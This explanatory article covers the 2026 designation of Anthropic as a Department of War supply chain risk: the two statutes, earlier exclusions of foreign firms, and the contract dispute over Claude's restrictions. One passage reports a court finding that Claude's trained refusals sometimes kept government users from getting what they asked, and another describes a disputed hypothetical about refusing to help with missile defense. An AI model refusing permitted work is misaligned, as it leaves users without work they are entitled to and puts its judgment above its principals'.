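# Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a Department of War supply chain risk

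## What a supply chain risk designation is in US law

On February 27, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, makes Claude, an AI model that the military was already using on classified networks. The company had refused to drop contract restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense (the Department, or the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) issued formal designations under two separate laws in letters dated March 3. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. A federal judge in California struck down one of them on August 27, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). On September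 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), so the Department may keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Anthropic asked that court on October 13 to reconsider. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably rehear the case.

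In procurement law, supply chain risk is the chance that someone who writes, hosts, installs or updates the software a government buys will tamper with it. Both laws let certain officials keep a supplier out of certain contracts if they first make a written determination about that risk. "Designation" is the everyday name for this determination, though neither law contains a power to "designate" a company as such. The legal effect on the supplier comes from the procurement actions that follow, which differ somewhat between the two laws.

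### Section 3252: the Department's own power

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, allows any of four officials to take a "covered procurement action" against a supplier: the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. They may also withhold information about the reasons for the action.

For this purpose, supply chain risk is the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" what the system does.

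Congress did not define "adversary", the word for whoever might do the harm. Because the word "may" requires only a possibility, the Secretary does not have to show that anyone has tampered with anything. Sabotage is deliberate damage. To "maliciously introduce unwanted function" is to add something harmful that the buyer did not ask for, such as a back door in a router, and "otherwise subvert" covers other ways of undermining a system. The tampering can affect the system's design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance, so a malicious software update counts as much as an altered chip. The tampering must serve to spy on the system, block access to it, interrupt it or make it work worse.

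A "covered system" is a national security system. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note for government contractors, lists the systems that qualify under the Department's procurement rules: information systems that involve intelligence work, national security cryptology, command and control of forces, or equipment integral to a weapon; systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions; and systems that the government keeps classified. Both the Department's own systems and contractors' systems can qualify. The power also extends to individual items of information technology that the Department buys to include in such a system, if losing their integrity could put the system at risk. An AI model that analysts use on a classified network easily fits these terms, but the same model probably does not when someone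 uses it on a laptop to draft unclassified press releases.

Before acting, the Secretary must consult "procurement or other relevant officials" and then find in writing that national security makes it necessary to use the power against a supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures" for dealing with the risk are "not reasonably available". To keep the reasons secret, the Secretary must also find that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them would.

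Congress did not specify what counts as a less intrusive measure, but the government has many ordinary ways to deal with an unsatisfactory supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, lists several. An agency can end a contract for breach or because ending it serves the government's interest. It can also change the work within the contract's general scope, or negotiate with a prime contractor (the firm that holds the government contract) to remove a subcontractor (a firm the prime contractor hires for part of the work). Whether any of these would have reduced a particular risk is a question of fact, and the word "reasonably" gives the Secretary some discretion in deciding it.

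The Secretary must also notify the congressional defense committees, and the intelligence committees if the system belongs to an intelligence program. The notice must summarize the risk assessment and the basis for the determination, including the milder measures the Department considered and why it did not use them. Section 3252 does not require the Secretary to warn the supplier beforehand or hear its side.

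These internal checks used to be stronger. Until Congress amended the law on December 23, 2024, the Secretary first needed a joint recommendation from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Department's chief information officer. They had to conclude, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security, that there was "a significant supply chain risk to a covered system". The acquisition under secretary also had to concur in the written determination, and the Secretary could not delegate the decision below a service acquisition executive, a military service's top buying official. The amendment repealed these requirements and replaced the joint recommendation with the duty to consult. The Secretary must still summarize a risk assessment for Congress, but the law no longer specifies who writes it.

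Section 3252 permits three kinds of action:

- excluding a supplier that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk;
- excluding a supplier whose proposal fails to get an acceptable rating on supply chain risk;
- refusing consent to a subcontract with a particular supplier, or directing a contractor to leave that supplier out.

Each action must take place "in the course of conducting a covered procurement". A covered procurement is a purchase that involves a covered system or item and whose terms already address supply chain risk through a specification, an evaluation factor or a contract clause. The Department's standard clause requires contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what they provide to the government. Mayer Brown points out that the clause governs the performance of covered defense contracts. It does not bar a contractor from doing other business with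 the excluded supplier.

### Section 4713: the power under the 2018 Act

Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Heads of executive agencies generally hold this power, not just Pentagon leaders, and it expires on December 31, 2033. The addendum to Anthropic's brief reprints the section.

Supply chain risk here is the danger that "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered article. The tampering can happen at any of the eight stages in section 3252 or at two more, "disposition" and "retirement", so the definition applies until somebody wipes or scraps the device. The tampering must serve to surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information it stores or transmits.

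"Covered article" is a much broader term than "national security system" and would include, for example, email software at a supply depot. It covers all kinds of information technology, including cloud computing services; telecommunications equipment and services; the processing of certain sensitive but unclassified information; and any hardware, software or service with "embedded or incidental information technology".

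The procedure is longer than under section 3252 and involves the supplier. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must review any risk assessment available through the government's information-sharing arrangements, find a "significant supply chain risk in a covered procurement", and jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the supplier of the recommendation and, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, of the information behind it. The supplier has 30 days to submit information and argument in opposition. The agency head may make the written determination only after considering that response and consulting the agency's chief information security officer.

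That determination must contain the same two findings as under section 3252, on necessity and on less intrusive measures. The agency head must also specify its scope, including whether it covers a single procurement or a class of them. The agency head must then notify Congress. The notice goes to more committees than under section 3252, and to the party leaders in both chambers, and it must include the joint recommendation itself. The agency head must review every determination once a year and amend the resulting actions where appropriate.

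The agency may take the same three actions as under section 3252. It may also find, because of supply chain risk, that a supplier is not a "responsible source", the procurement term for a firm fit to receive a contract. As under section 3252, the action must take place during a covered procurement. According to the D.C. Circuit's outline of the law, once the agency head has made the determination, the agency may take all the procurement actions that the determination covers.

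### The urgency exception

Thirty days could be too long to wait if somebody has just found malicious code in a military network, so Section 4713 has an exception for cases in which the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power. Congress did not define "urgent national security interest."

In an urgent case, the agency head may temporarily delay notifying the supplier and Congress, and may make the written determination without waiting for the supplier's reply. The agency head can then exclude the supplier at once, and has 60 days from the determination to act on it. These steps are allowed only "to the extent necessary to address such national security interest".

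The agency head must complete the missed steps "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest. These include notifying the supplier, promptly considering any information the supplier submits, and modifying the determination where appropriate. The agency head must also give Congress a description of the urgent interest and notify it of any procurement action within seven days of that action.

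The urgency exception lets an agency head notify and hear from the supplier after the decision instead of before it, so the supplier has to seek the reversal of a decision its customers may already have acted on. The agency head may postpone only a few steps. The joint recommendation is not one of them, and the determination must still include the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. Anthropic argued in its brief that the Secretary may "reorder—but not ignore" the required steps. Section 3252 has no urgency exception and hardly needs one, since it gives the supplier no right to advance notice.

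### The two definitions side by side

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "otherwise manipulate" |
| What they would tamper with | a national security system | almost any information technology an agency buys |
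| At what stage | design through maintenance | design through retirement |
| To what end | surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |

The differences are easy to overlook when the threat is a foreign spy agency, which is both an "adversary" and a "person", and whose hidden code would both "subvert" and "manipulate" a system. They become important when the supplier is a domestic company and the government objects to limits the company has placed on its own product.

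An American software firm might openly build restrictions into its program and be able to tighten them in a later version. To use section 3252 against the firm, the Secretary would have to identify an adversary. The adversary need not be the firm itself, since a hostile government might work through an innocent supplier. But if the firm's own conduct is the only concern, the firm has to be the adversary, and it is not obvious that bargaining hard makes a company one. Section 4713 avoids this difficulty because it refers to "any person", which includes a company or any of its employees.

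The two definitions also use different verbs. To "subvert" a system is to undermine it, while to "manipulate" it can mean either to interfere with it underhandedly or simply to handle or control it. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and both "sabotage" and "maliciously" imply ill will. If "otherwise manipulate" does too, section 4713 covers only hostile tampering. Read by itself, the phrase might also cover a supplier that openly and in good faith alters its product against the customer's wishes. The last part of each definition raises a similar problem, because to "degrade" a system is to make it worse, but a supplier can manipulate how a product functions without making it worse.

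Anthropic argued for the narrow reading. Its brief describes section 4713 as aimed at "covert, hostile acts by anti-American actors" and cites a Senate report that gave a Russian software vendor and two Chinese telecommunications companies as examples of the danger. The statutory text supports a reasonable counterargument. Congress enacted the "adversary" definition in August 2018 and the "any person" definition that December, and courts usually presume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning. Section 4713 also forbids an agency to act against an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership", which suggests that Congress did not intend nationality to be the test. Neither point settles how much malice the verbs require. The courts in California and Washington each had to interpret one of the two definitions, and a ruling on one does not decide the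 meaning of the other.

### Where a supplier can sue

Section 3252 does not assign challenges to any particular court, but it restricts review when the Secretary has used the power to withhold information. In that case, nobody can contest the action in a bid protest (a competitor's formal complaint about a contract award) before the Government Accountability Office, or "in any Federal court". Otherwise, a supplier can sue in a federal district court. Anthropic did so in California, relying on the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which judges review federal agencies' decisions.

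Challenges under section 4713 can go to one place only. A companion provision, section 1327 of title 41, gives the supplier 60 days from notification to file a petition with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, whose jurisdiction over such claims is exclusive. Only the Supreme Court can review the result. The judges must hold an action unlawful if they find it:

- arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion;
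- contrary to a constitutional right;
- beyond the agency's statutory authority;
- without substantial support in the record;
- out of line with the required procedures.

The record consists of the information the official relied on. Its classified parts go only to the judges, so a supplier may have to contest a decision without seeing some of the evidence for it.

A company that receives both designations therefore has to challenge them in two separate cases, even if the government gives the same reasons for both. Anthropic filed its two cases on March 9, 2026. By April, according to *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, a note from the law firm Kilpatrick, the California judge had temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, but the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the one under section 4713.

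### Debarment and government-wide orders

News reports often call what happened to Anthropic a blacklisting, a word that also fits two other procedures which the government did not use.

Debarment is the usual way to exclude a company from all federal contracting. It depends on whether the contractor is fit to do business with the government, and the procurement regulations list the causes, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. The contractor gets advance notice and a formal process for opposing debarment, which agencies may use only to protect the government's interests, not to punish. Soon after the February 27 announcement, Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* noted that the administration could use this process to seek a ban across all agencies but did not appear to be doing so. The two supply chain powers are narrower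 because they apply only to particular kinds of procurement, but an agency head who applies section 4713 to every covered procurement at once can come close to debarring a company from that agency. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had been "de facto debarred" from the Department in this way.

FASCSA exclusion and removal orders are harder to tell apart from a section 4713 designation because they come from the same Act and use the same statutory definition of supply chain risk. They begin with a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which has members from seven or more agencies and a chair from the White House budget office. An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of agencies' purchases, and a removal order makes agencies take a product out of systems they already run. The supplier has 30 days to object to the recommendation. Three officials then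 decide, each for a different part of the government: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A government-wide exclusion requires orders from all three.

Under section 4713, by contrast, one agency head acts for one agency and needs no recommendation from the Council. The same is true of section 3252, as Mayer Brown (2026) observed on March 2, before the formal letters went out. The firm's March 10 note blurs this distinction by discussing the section 4713 letter under the heading of a "FASCSA order" and describing the duties that such orders place on contractors. Contractors must check a federal database for new orders at least every three months, and must report within three business days of finding that they have supplied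 or used an excluded product in their government work. But according to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the government issued no exclusion order against Anthropic or its products in the first half of 2026.

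## How Huawei, Kaspersky and other firms were excluded before 2026

When the Department formally designated Anthropic in March 2026, news reports often compared the company with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* (2026) described a label that "until now was reserved for firms from adversary countries". Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*, written just after the February 27 announcement, called it "typically reserved" for such firms. The public record shows no history of the Department applying this label to foreign companies, although both phrases suggest one. The US government excluded Huawei and several other foreign suppliers before 2026 under other laws, whose effects on contractors varied a good deal.

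| Year | Company | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Kaspersky | Homeland Security directive to civilian agencies | federal information security law |
| 2017 | Kaspersky | ban on federal use | section 1634 of the 2018 defense act |
| 2018 | Huawei, ZTE | ban on federal purchases and on contracts with users | section 889 of the 2019 defense act |
| 2020 | Huawei, ZTE | Federal Communications Commission designation | the Commission's rules on telecommunications subsidies |
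| 2024 | Kaspersky | Commerce Department ban on sales in the United States | rules on technology from foreign adversaries |
| 2025 | Acronis | exclusion and removal order for intelligence agencies | FASCSA, sections 1321–1328 of title 41 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | two designations by the Department | section 3252 and section 4713 |

### Huawei and ZTE

Congress banned Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, by naming them in section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Part A of that section bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services in which the two companies' products are a substantial or essential component. Part B bars agencies from contracting with any firm that uses such equipment or services, even if only in work unrelated to the government. An engineering company that uses Huawei switches in its commercial offices can therefore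 become ineligible to design a bridge for the Army. Despite some exceptions and a waiver process, Part B gives contractors a strong reason to remove the equipment from their whole business.

Section 889 contains no findings about what either company had done. The government's concern is clearer from a clause that lets the Secretary of Defense add other suppliers to the ban if the Secretary reasonably believes they are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the Chinese government.

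The same act, signed in August 2018, also renewed the Department's own exclusion power and moved it into the permanent code as what is now section 3252. That power could not have replaced the separate ban on Huawei and ZTE, since it applies only to purchases for national security systems and gives the Secretary no say over a contractor's other business. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) draw the same contrast in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, writing that restricting contractors' own use of Huawei equipment "took an act of Congress". Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* cites Part B as an example of what Congress writes when it wants to cut a company off from the government's contractors altogether.

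The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and internet carriers, separately designated both companies as threats to national security in June 2020. Axios reports that the Commission cited security flaws in Huawei's equipment and the company's close ties to the Chinese government. The designation barred carriers from spending money from the Universal Service Fund, a federal subsidy for service in places such as rural areas, on the two companies' products, but it did not determine who could sell to the Pentagon.

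The word "designation" may have caused some of the confusion in the press. Gizmodo's *Whatever This Is, We've Never Seen Anything Like It* correctly stated that companies like Huawei had received a similar designation "under a different authority".

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian company best known for antivirus software. Such software needs access to nearly every file on a computer, and the vendor has to update it constantly. An intelligence service that could direct the vendor could use the same access to copy files or install malicious code.

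In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60, and start removing them after 90 unless told otherwise. The department cited ties between certain Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence. It also cited Russian laws that let intelligence agencies compel a company's help and intercept communications crossing Russian networks, so the risk did not depend on whether Kaspersky wanted to cooperate. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy, and the department gave it a chance to respond in writing.

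Congress followed in December 2017 with section 1634 of the 2018 defense act, which barred every federal agency from using Kaspersky products starting October 1, 2018. The procurement rule that implements the ban also bars contractors from supplying Kaspersky products to the government or using them to develop what they deliver under a contract. Unlike Part B of section 889, the rule lets a contractor run Kaspersky software on computers it uses only for other customers.

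Kaspersky argued in court that the ban was a legislative punishment, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, accepting that Congress had acted to protect federal networks.

In 2024, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from providing antivirus services in the United States, to private customers as well as government agencies. According to Axios, the department cited Russia's cyberwarfare capabilities and its ability to influence the company's operations. Axios also notes that the ban targeted a subsidiary based in the United States. Even before 2026, then, a US-based company could be excluded, at least when its parent was Russian.

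### Acronis and the first published FASCSA order

Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, is the closest precedent in legal terms, because the government excluded it under the same 2018 Act that contains section 4713. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the order on September 15, 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) identifies it as the first public order under the Act. The order excluded Acronis from the intelligence agencies' purchases and required the removal of its products from those agencies' systems and from systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of tightly restricted intelligence.

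The government did not publish its reasons for the order against Acronis. The notice in the federal contracting database, reproduced in the law firm Wiley's alert *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025), refers only to "information as was relayed to Acronis in the Notice to Source document". It gives July 11 as the order's active date, two months before publication. Endrias and Rozenshtein mention reported Russian ties, which would fit the pattern of the Kaspersky case, but the notice does not confirm that these were the grounds.

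Contractors whose contracts contained the relevant clause had to look for Acronis products in their government work, including the work of subcontractors at any tier. They had to submit an initial report within three days and a second within another ten business days. Affected agencies could also modify existing contracts to require removal. The prohibition covered Acronis software used in performing the contract, even if it was not part of the final product.

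The order soon affected purchasing outside intelligence work. On September 18 the General Services Administration, which runs the large catalog contracts that many agencies buy from, announced that it had removed Acronis products from its online store and would change its contracts to exclude them. Wiley added that the Federal Communications Commission might put Acronis on its own list of risky equipment and services, because the commission must draw on decisions like this one.

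None of this involved section 4713. The notice cites sections 1321 to 1328 of title 41, which govern exclusion and removal orders. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, also treats those orders as separate from procurement actions under section 4713. Endrias and Rozenshtein found no publicly reported use of the Act other than against Acronis, so section 4713 apparently had no publicly reported use before the Department applied it to Anthropic. Anthropic's brief calls the section "rarely used", which may overstate how often it had been used.

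### Had anyone used section 3252 before?

Congress first passed Section 3252 in December 2010, as section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor, traces the law to a Senate report that warned about the "globalization of the information technology industry" and attacks on the Department's networks. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

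This history supports a weaker version of the claim in the press. Congress wrote the law mainly with foreign enemies in mind but did not limit it to them, and terrorists or "other hostile elements" can be American. The California court did not rule out domestic adversaries either. In explaining why the law gives suppliers no advance notice, it presumed only that "most hostile adversaries are foreign actors".

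Sources disagree about whether the Department had ever used its power under section 3252. A comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) says the section "has historically been applied to adversary-linked vendors such as China's Huawei". TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports a similar view from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which named both Huawei and Kaspersky. But Just Security found no public record of any company designated under the section, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the Pentagon had never publicly designated one.

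The second group is more convincing. The well-documented measures against Huawei and Kaspersky all have another legal basis, and laws that cover the same companies and the same kind of risk are easy to confuse. However, the lack of a public record does not prove that the Department never used section 3252, because that section allows it to act in secret.

The Secretary can classify both the determination and the notice to Congress. When limiting disclosure, the Secretary tells the "appropriate parties" only what they need to know to carry out the exclusion. The Secretary must also confidentially warn other agencies that may face the same risk. A prime contractor might learn that it has to drop a certain chip supplier without learning why, and the supplier might assume that it had lost the business to a competitor. There is good reason for this secrecy, since an announcement could alert a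 foreign intelligence service that the Department had discovered its back door.

Secrecy also makes cases less likely to come to light through litigation, because a decision to limit disclosure restricts bid protests and court review. Endrias and Rozenshtein, writing a week before Anthropic sued, found no case law interpreting either section 3252 or the 2018 Act.

The Department's better-known public label for companies, "Chinese military company", comes from a separate law. Endrias and Rozenshtein describe two cases from 2021 in which a federal court in Washington temporarily blocked that label for Luokung, a mapping technology firm, and Xiaomi, a phone maker. In Luokung's case, the court objected that the Department had given no basis, notice or chance to respond. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the label affected a legally protected interest of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser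 sensors, because it damaged the company's reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. These cases are useful precedents on how the Department must treat a company it labels a security concern, but they are not earlier uses of section 3252.

### In what sense Anthropic was the first

Anthropic said the label had "never before" been "publicly applied" to an American company, and an AFP report carried by Space War described Anthropic as the first US company "publicly given" the designation. The word "publicly" is needed for accuracy because an earlier designation could be secret.

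On the available evidence, Anthropic is the first company of any nationality that the Department is publicly known to have designated under section 3252, and apparently also the first under section 4713. The government had already excluded other suppliers over fears for its supply chain, including Kaspersky and its US subsidiary. The comparison with Huawei is reasonable if it refers to the kind of threat that Congress had in mind, but Huawei had not received the same designation.

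Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky were each foreign or had a foreign parent, and US officials feared that a hostile government could use their products to spy on or disrupt American systems. Acronis, a Swiss company that reportedly had ties to Russia, was also excluded, but the reasons were not published.

Anthropic is an American company. Endrias and Rozenshtein describe the stakes held by sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as passive investments from allied nations. The company says it gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. According to the California court, the memorandum behind the section 3252 designation treated Anthropic itself as the "hostile party" that might tamper with Claude.

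## The dispute over military use of Claude, July 2025 to February 26, 2026

### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude had been available on classified military networks for more than a year when the Department called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two larger companies, Amazon and Palantir, helped Anthropic get onto those networks. Amazon had handled classified material for US intelligence agencies since a 2013 deal, and it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. According to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that relationship made it easier for Anthropic to enter the military's closed systems. Palantir is a data analysis company and longtime defense contractor.

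In November 2024, Palantir began offering Claude inside its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that both companies held Impact Level 6 accreditation, which allows a system to hold data classified up to the secret level. Claude later became available through Amazon's top secret cloud as well. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, usually as one component of a larger program. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people at Palantir who estimate that language models make up about 10 to 20 percent of a typical custom application.

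Anthropic also won a direct contract in July 2025. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14. Anthropic's award was a two-year "other transaction agreement" for prototypes, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic said its staff would help the Department find the best uses for advanced AI, build prototypes fine-tuned on the Department's data, and study how adversaries might misuse the technology. The company's announcement listed "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude suited national security work.

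### The two restrictions

Anthropic sells every model under a usage policy, a set of contract terms on what customers may do with the model. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic says that the Department first used Claude under this policy and an addendum for government customers, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, among other things. According to the brief, the Department did not object at the time. The same restrictions were in force when a Pentagon security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

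The clearest public wording of the two restrictions comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*:

- "Mass domestic surveillance." Amodei contrasts this with lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, which the company supports.
- "Fully autonomous weapons", which he defines as weapons that "automate selecting and engaging targets" with no human involved. Partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, fall outside the ban.

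Under this wording, the military could use Claude in a drone that finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike, but not in one that chooses and attacks a target by itself. Missile defense is a harder case because an interceptor may have to launch before anyone has time to decide. Anthropic says every version of the contract language it proposed allowed missile defense.

Anthropic had already loosened other limits for national security customers. Ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, so the company trained separate models, called Claude Gov, to handle them. In the contract talks, it also offered to relax the rest of its usage policy if the two restrictions stayed. PPC Land cites a CBS News interview in which Amodei said Anthropic accepted roughly 98 to 99 percent of uses.

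Anthropic limited Claude through training as well as through contract terms. It trains its models to decline certain requests, and they do so without anyone at the company making a decision. The D.C. Circuit later found that Anthropic's restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both statements can be true, since not all government users are in the military and a refused request need not obstruct an operation. But the Department had some reason to worry about the model's behavior as well as the contract, and deleting two clauses would not have resolved the worry about behavior.

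### The demand for "any lawful use"

According to Anthropic's brief, the Department first asked for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Separately, Albergotti reports that Anthropic annoyed the White House that month by turning down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

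Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on January 9, 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The memorandum did not mention Anthropic. Officials later also used the phrase "all lawful purposes" for the same demand.

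Defense One (2026) explained that, under the new language, a use of AI would only have to meet the legal standard that the Department applies to force in general, not a higher standard for AI. The rest of the memorandum also emphasizes speed over caution. Hegseth told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend).

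Three days later he said in a speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Albergotti took this as a reference to Anthropic.

### The query about the Maduro operation

By then the two sides were also quarreling over the use of Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. US forces carried out the raid on January 3, and Cuba and Venezuela say it killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said that the military used Claude during the operation and not only to prepare for it. Nobody has disclosed what the military used it for. Albergotti writes that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but he thinks it played no meaningful part in the capture.

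The quarrel was about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the raid. A senior administration official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". According to the official, the question alarmed the Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Albergotti writes that the exchange took place during a regular check-in between the two companies. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* cites a milder account from The Wall Street Journal, in which an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used Claude.

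Anthropic called the government's version false. A spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department, or with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Another source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the company's usage policy in every case.

The denial does not rule out that someone at Anthropic asked a question during a routine call. The two sides mainly dispute whether any such question conveyed an objection. The government's evidence on that point, as far as officials have described it, is a Palantir executive's impression of a colleague's tone. No published account suggests that Anthropic tried to stop the operation or threatened to withdraw Claude. Still, an official who depends on a product in combat might reasonably want to know whether its maker is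 having second thoughts. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to this worry, writing that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

The Maduro episode made the conflict worse but did not start it, since the Department had been asking for "all lawful uses" since September.

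### Emil Michael's negotiations with Amodei

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, led the talks for the Department. He said a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false", and sources close to the company say it offered an exception for missile defense. The Washington Post describes an intercontinental ballistic missile instead and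 puts the meeting in January.

There is no public transcript, so it is hard to know what Amodei said. His position on missile defense was clear by late February, because he repeated to Hegseth in person that the military could use Claude for it. But to the Department, the anecdote showed that one exception would not be enough. If Anthropic had to write one for missile defense, officials might need another for the next unforeseen situation.

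The talks continued by email. At the start of a message to Michael on the night of Sunday, February 15, Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*). A court filing made the correspondence public at the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from the emails that the two men were arguing over who decides how the military uses advanced AI, not over access to Claude.

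Meanwhile, officials threatened Anthropic through the press. On February 15, Axios reported that the Pentagon might cut its ties with Anthropic. The next day it reported that Hegseth was considering the supply chain label. A senior official told Fox News that the Department might make all its vendors and contractors "certify that they don't use any Anthropic models".

Politics probably added to the hostility. Anthropic had lobbied against federal limits on state AI laws, hired former Biden administration officials and criticized the sale of American AI chips to China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" in October 2025. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies the use of AI in war, told The Washington Post that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".

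### The February 24 meeting and the ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon on Tuesday, February 24. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) lists the officials who joined them: Michael, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, acquisition under secretary Michael Duffy, spokesman Sean Parnell and general counsel Earl Matthews. One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", and another source called it cordial.

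Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with Anthropic, according to the company's brief. He also said he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. When he brought up the Palantir conversation, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concerns about the raid.

The meeting ended with an ultimatum for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, or face three possible penalties.

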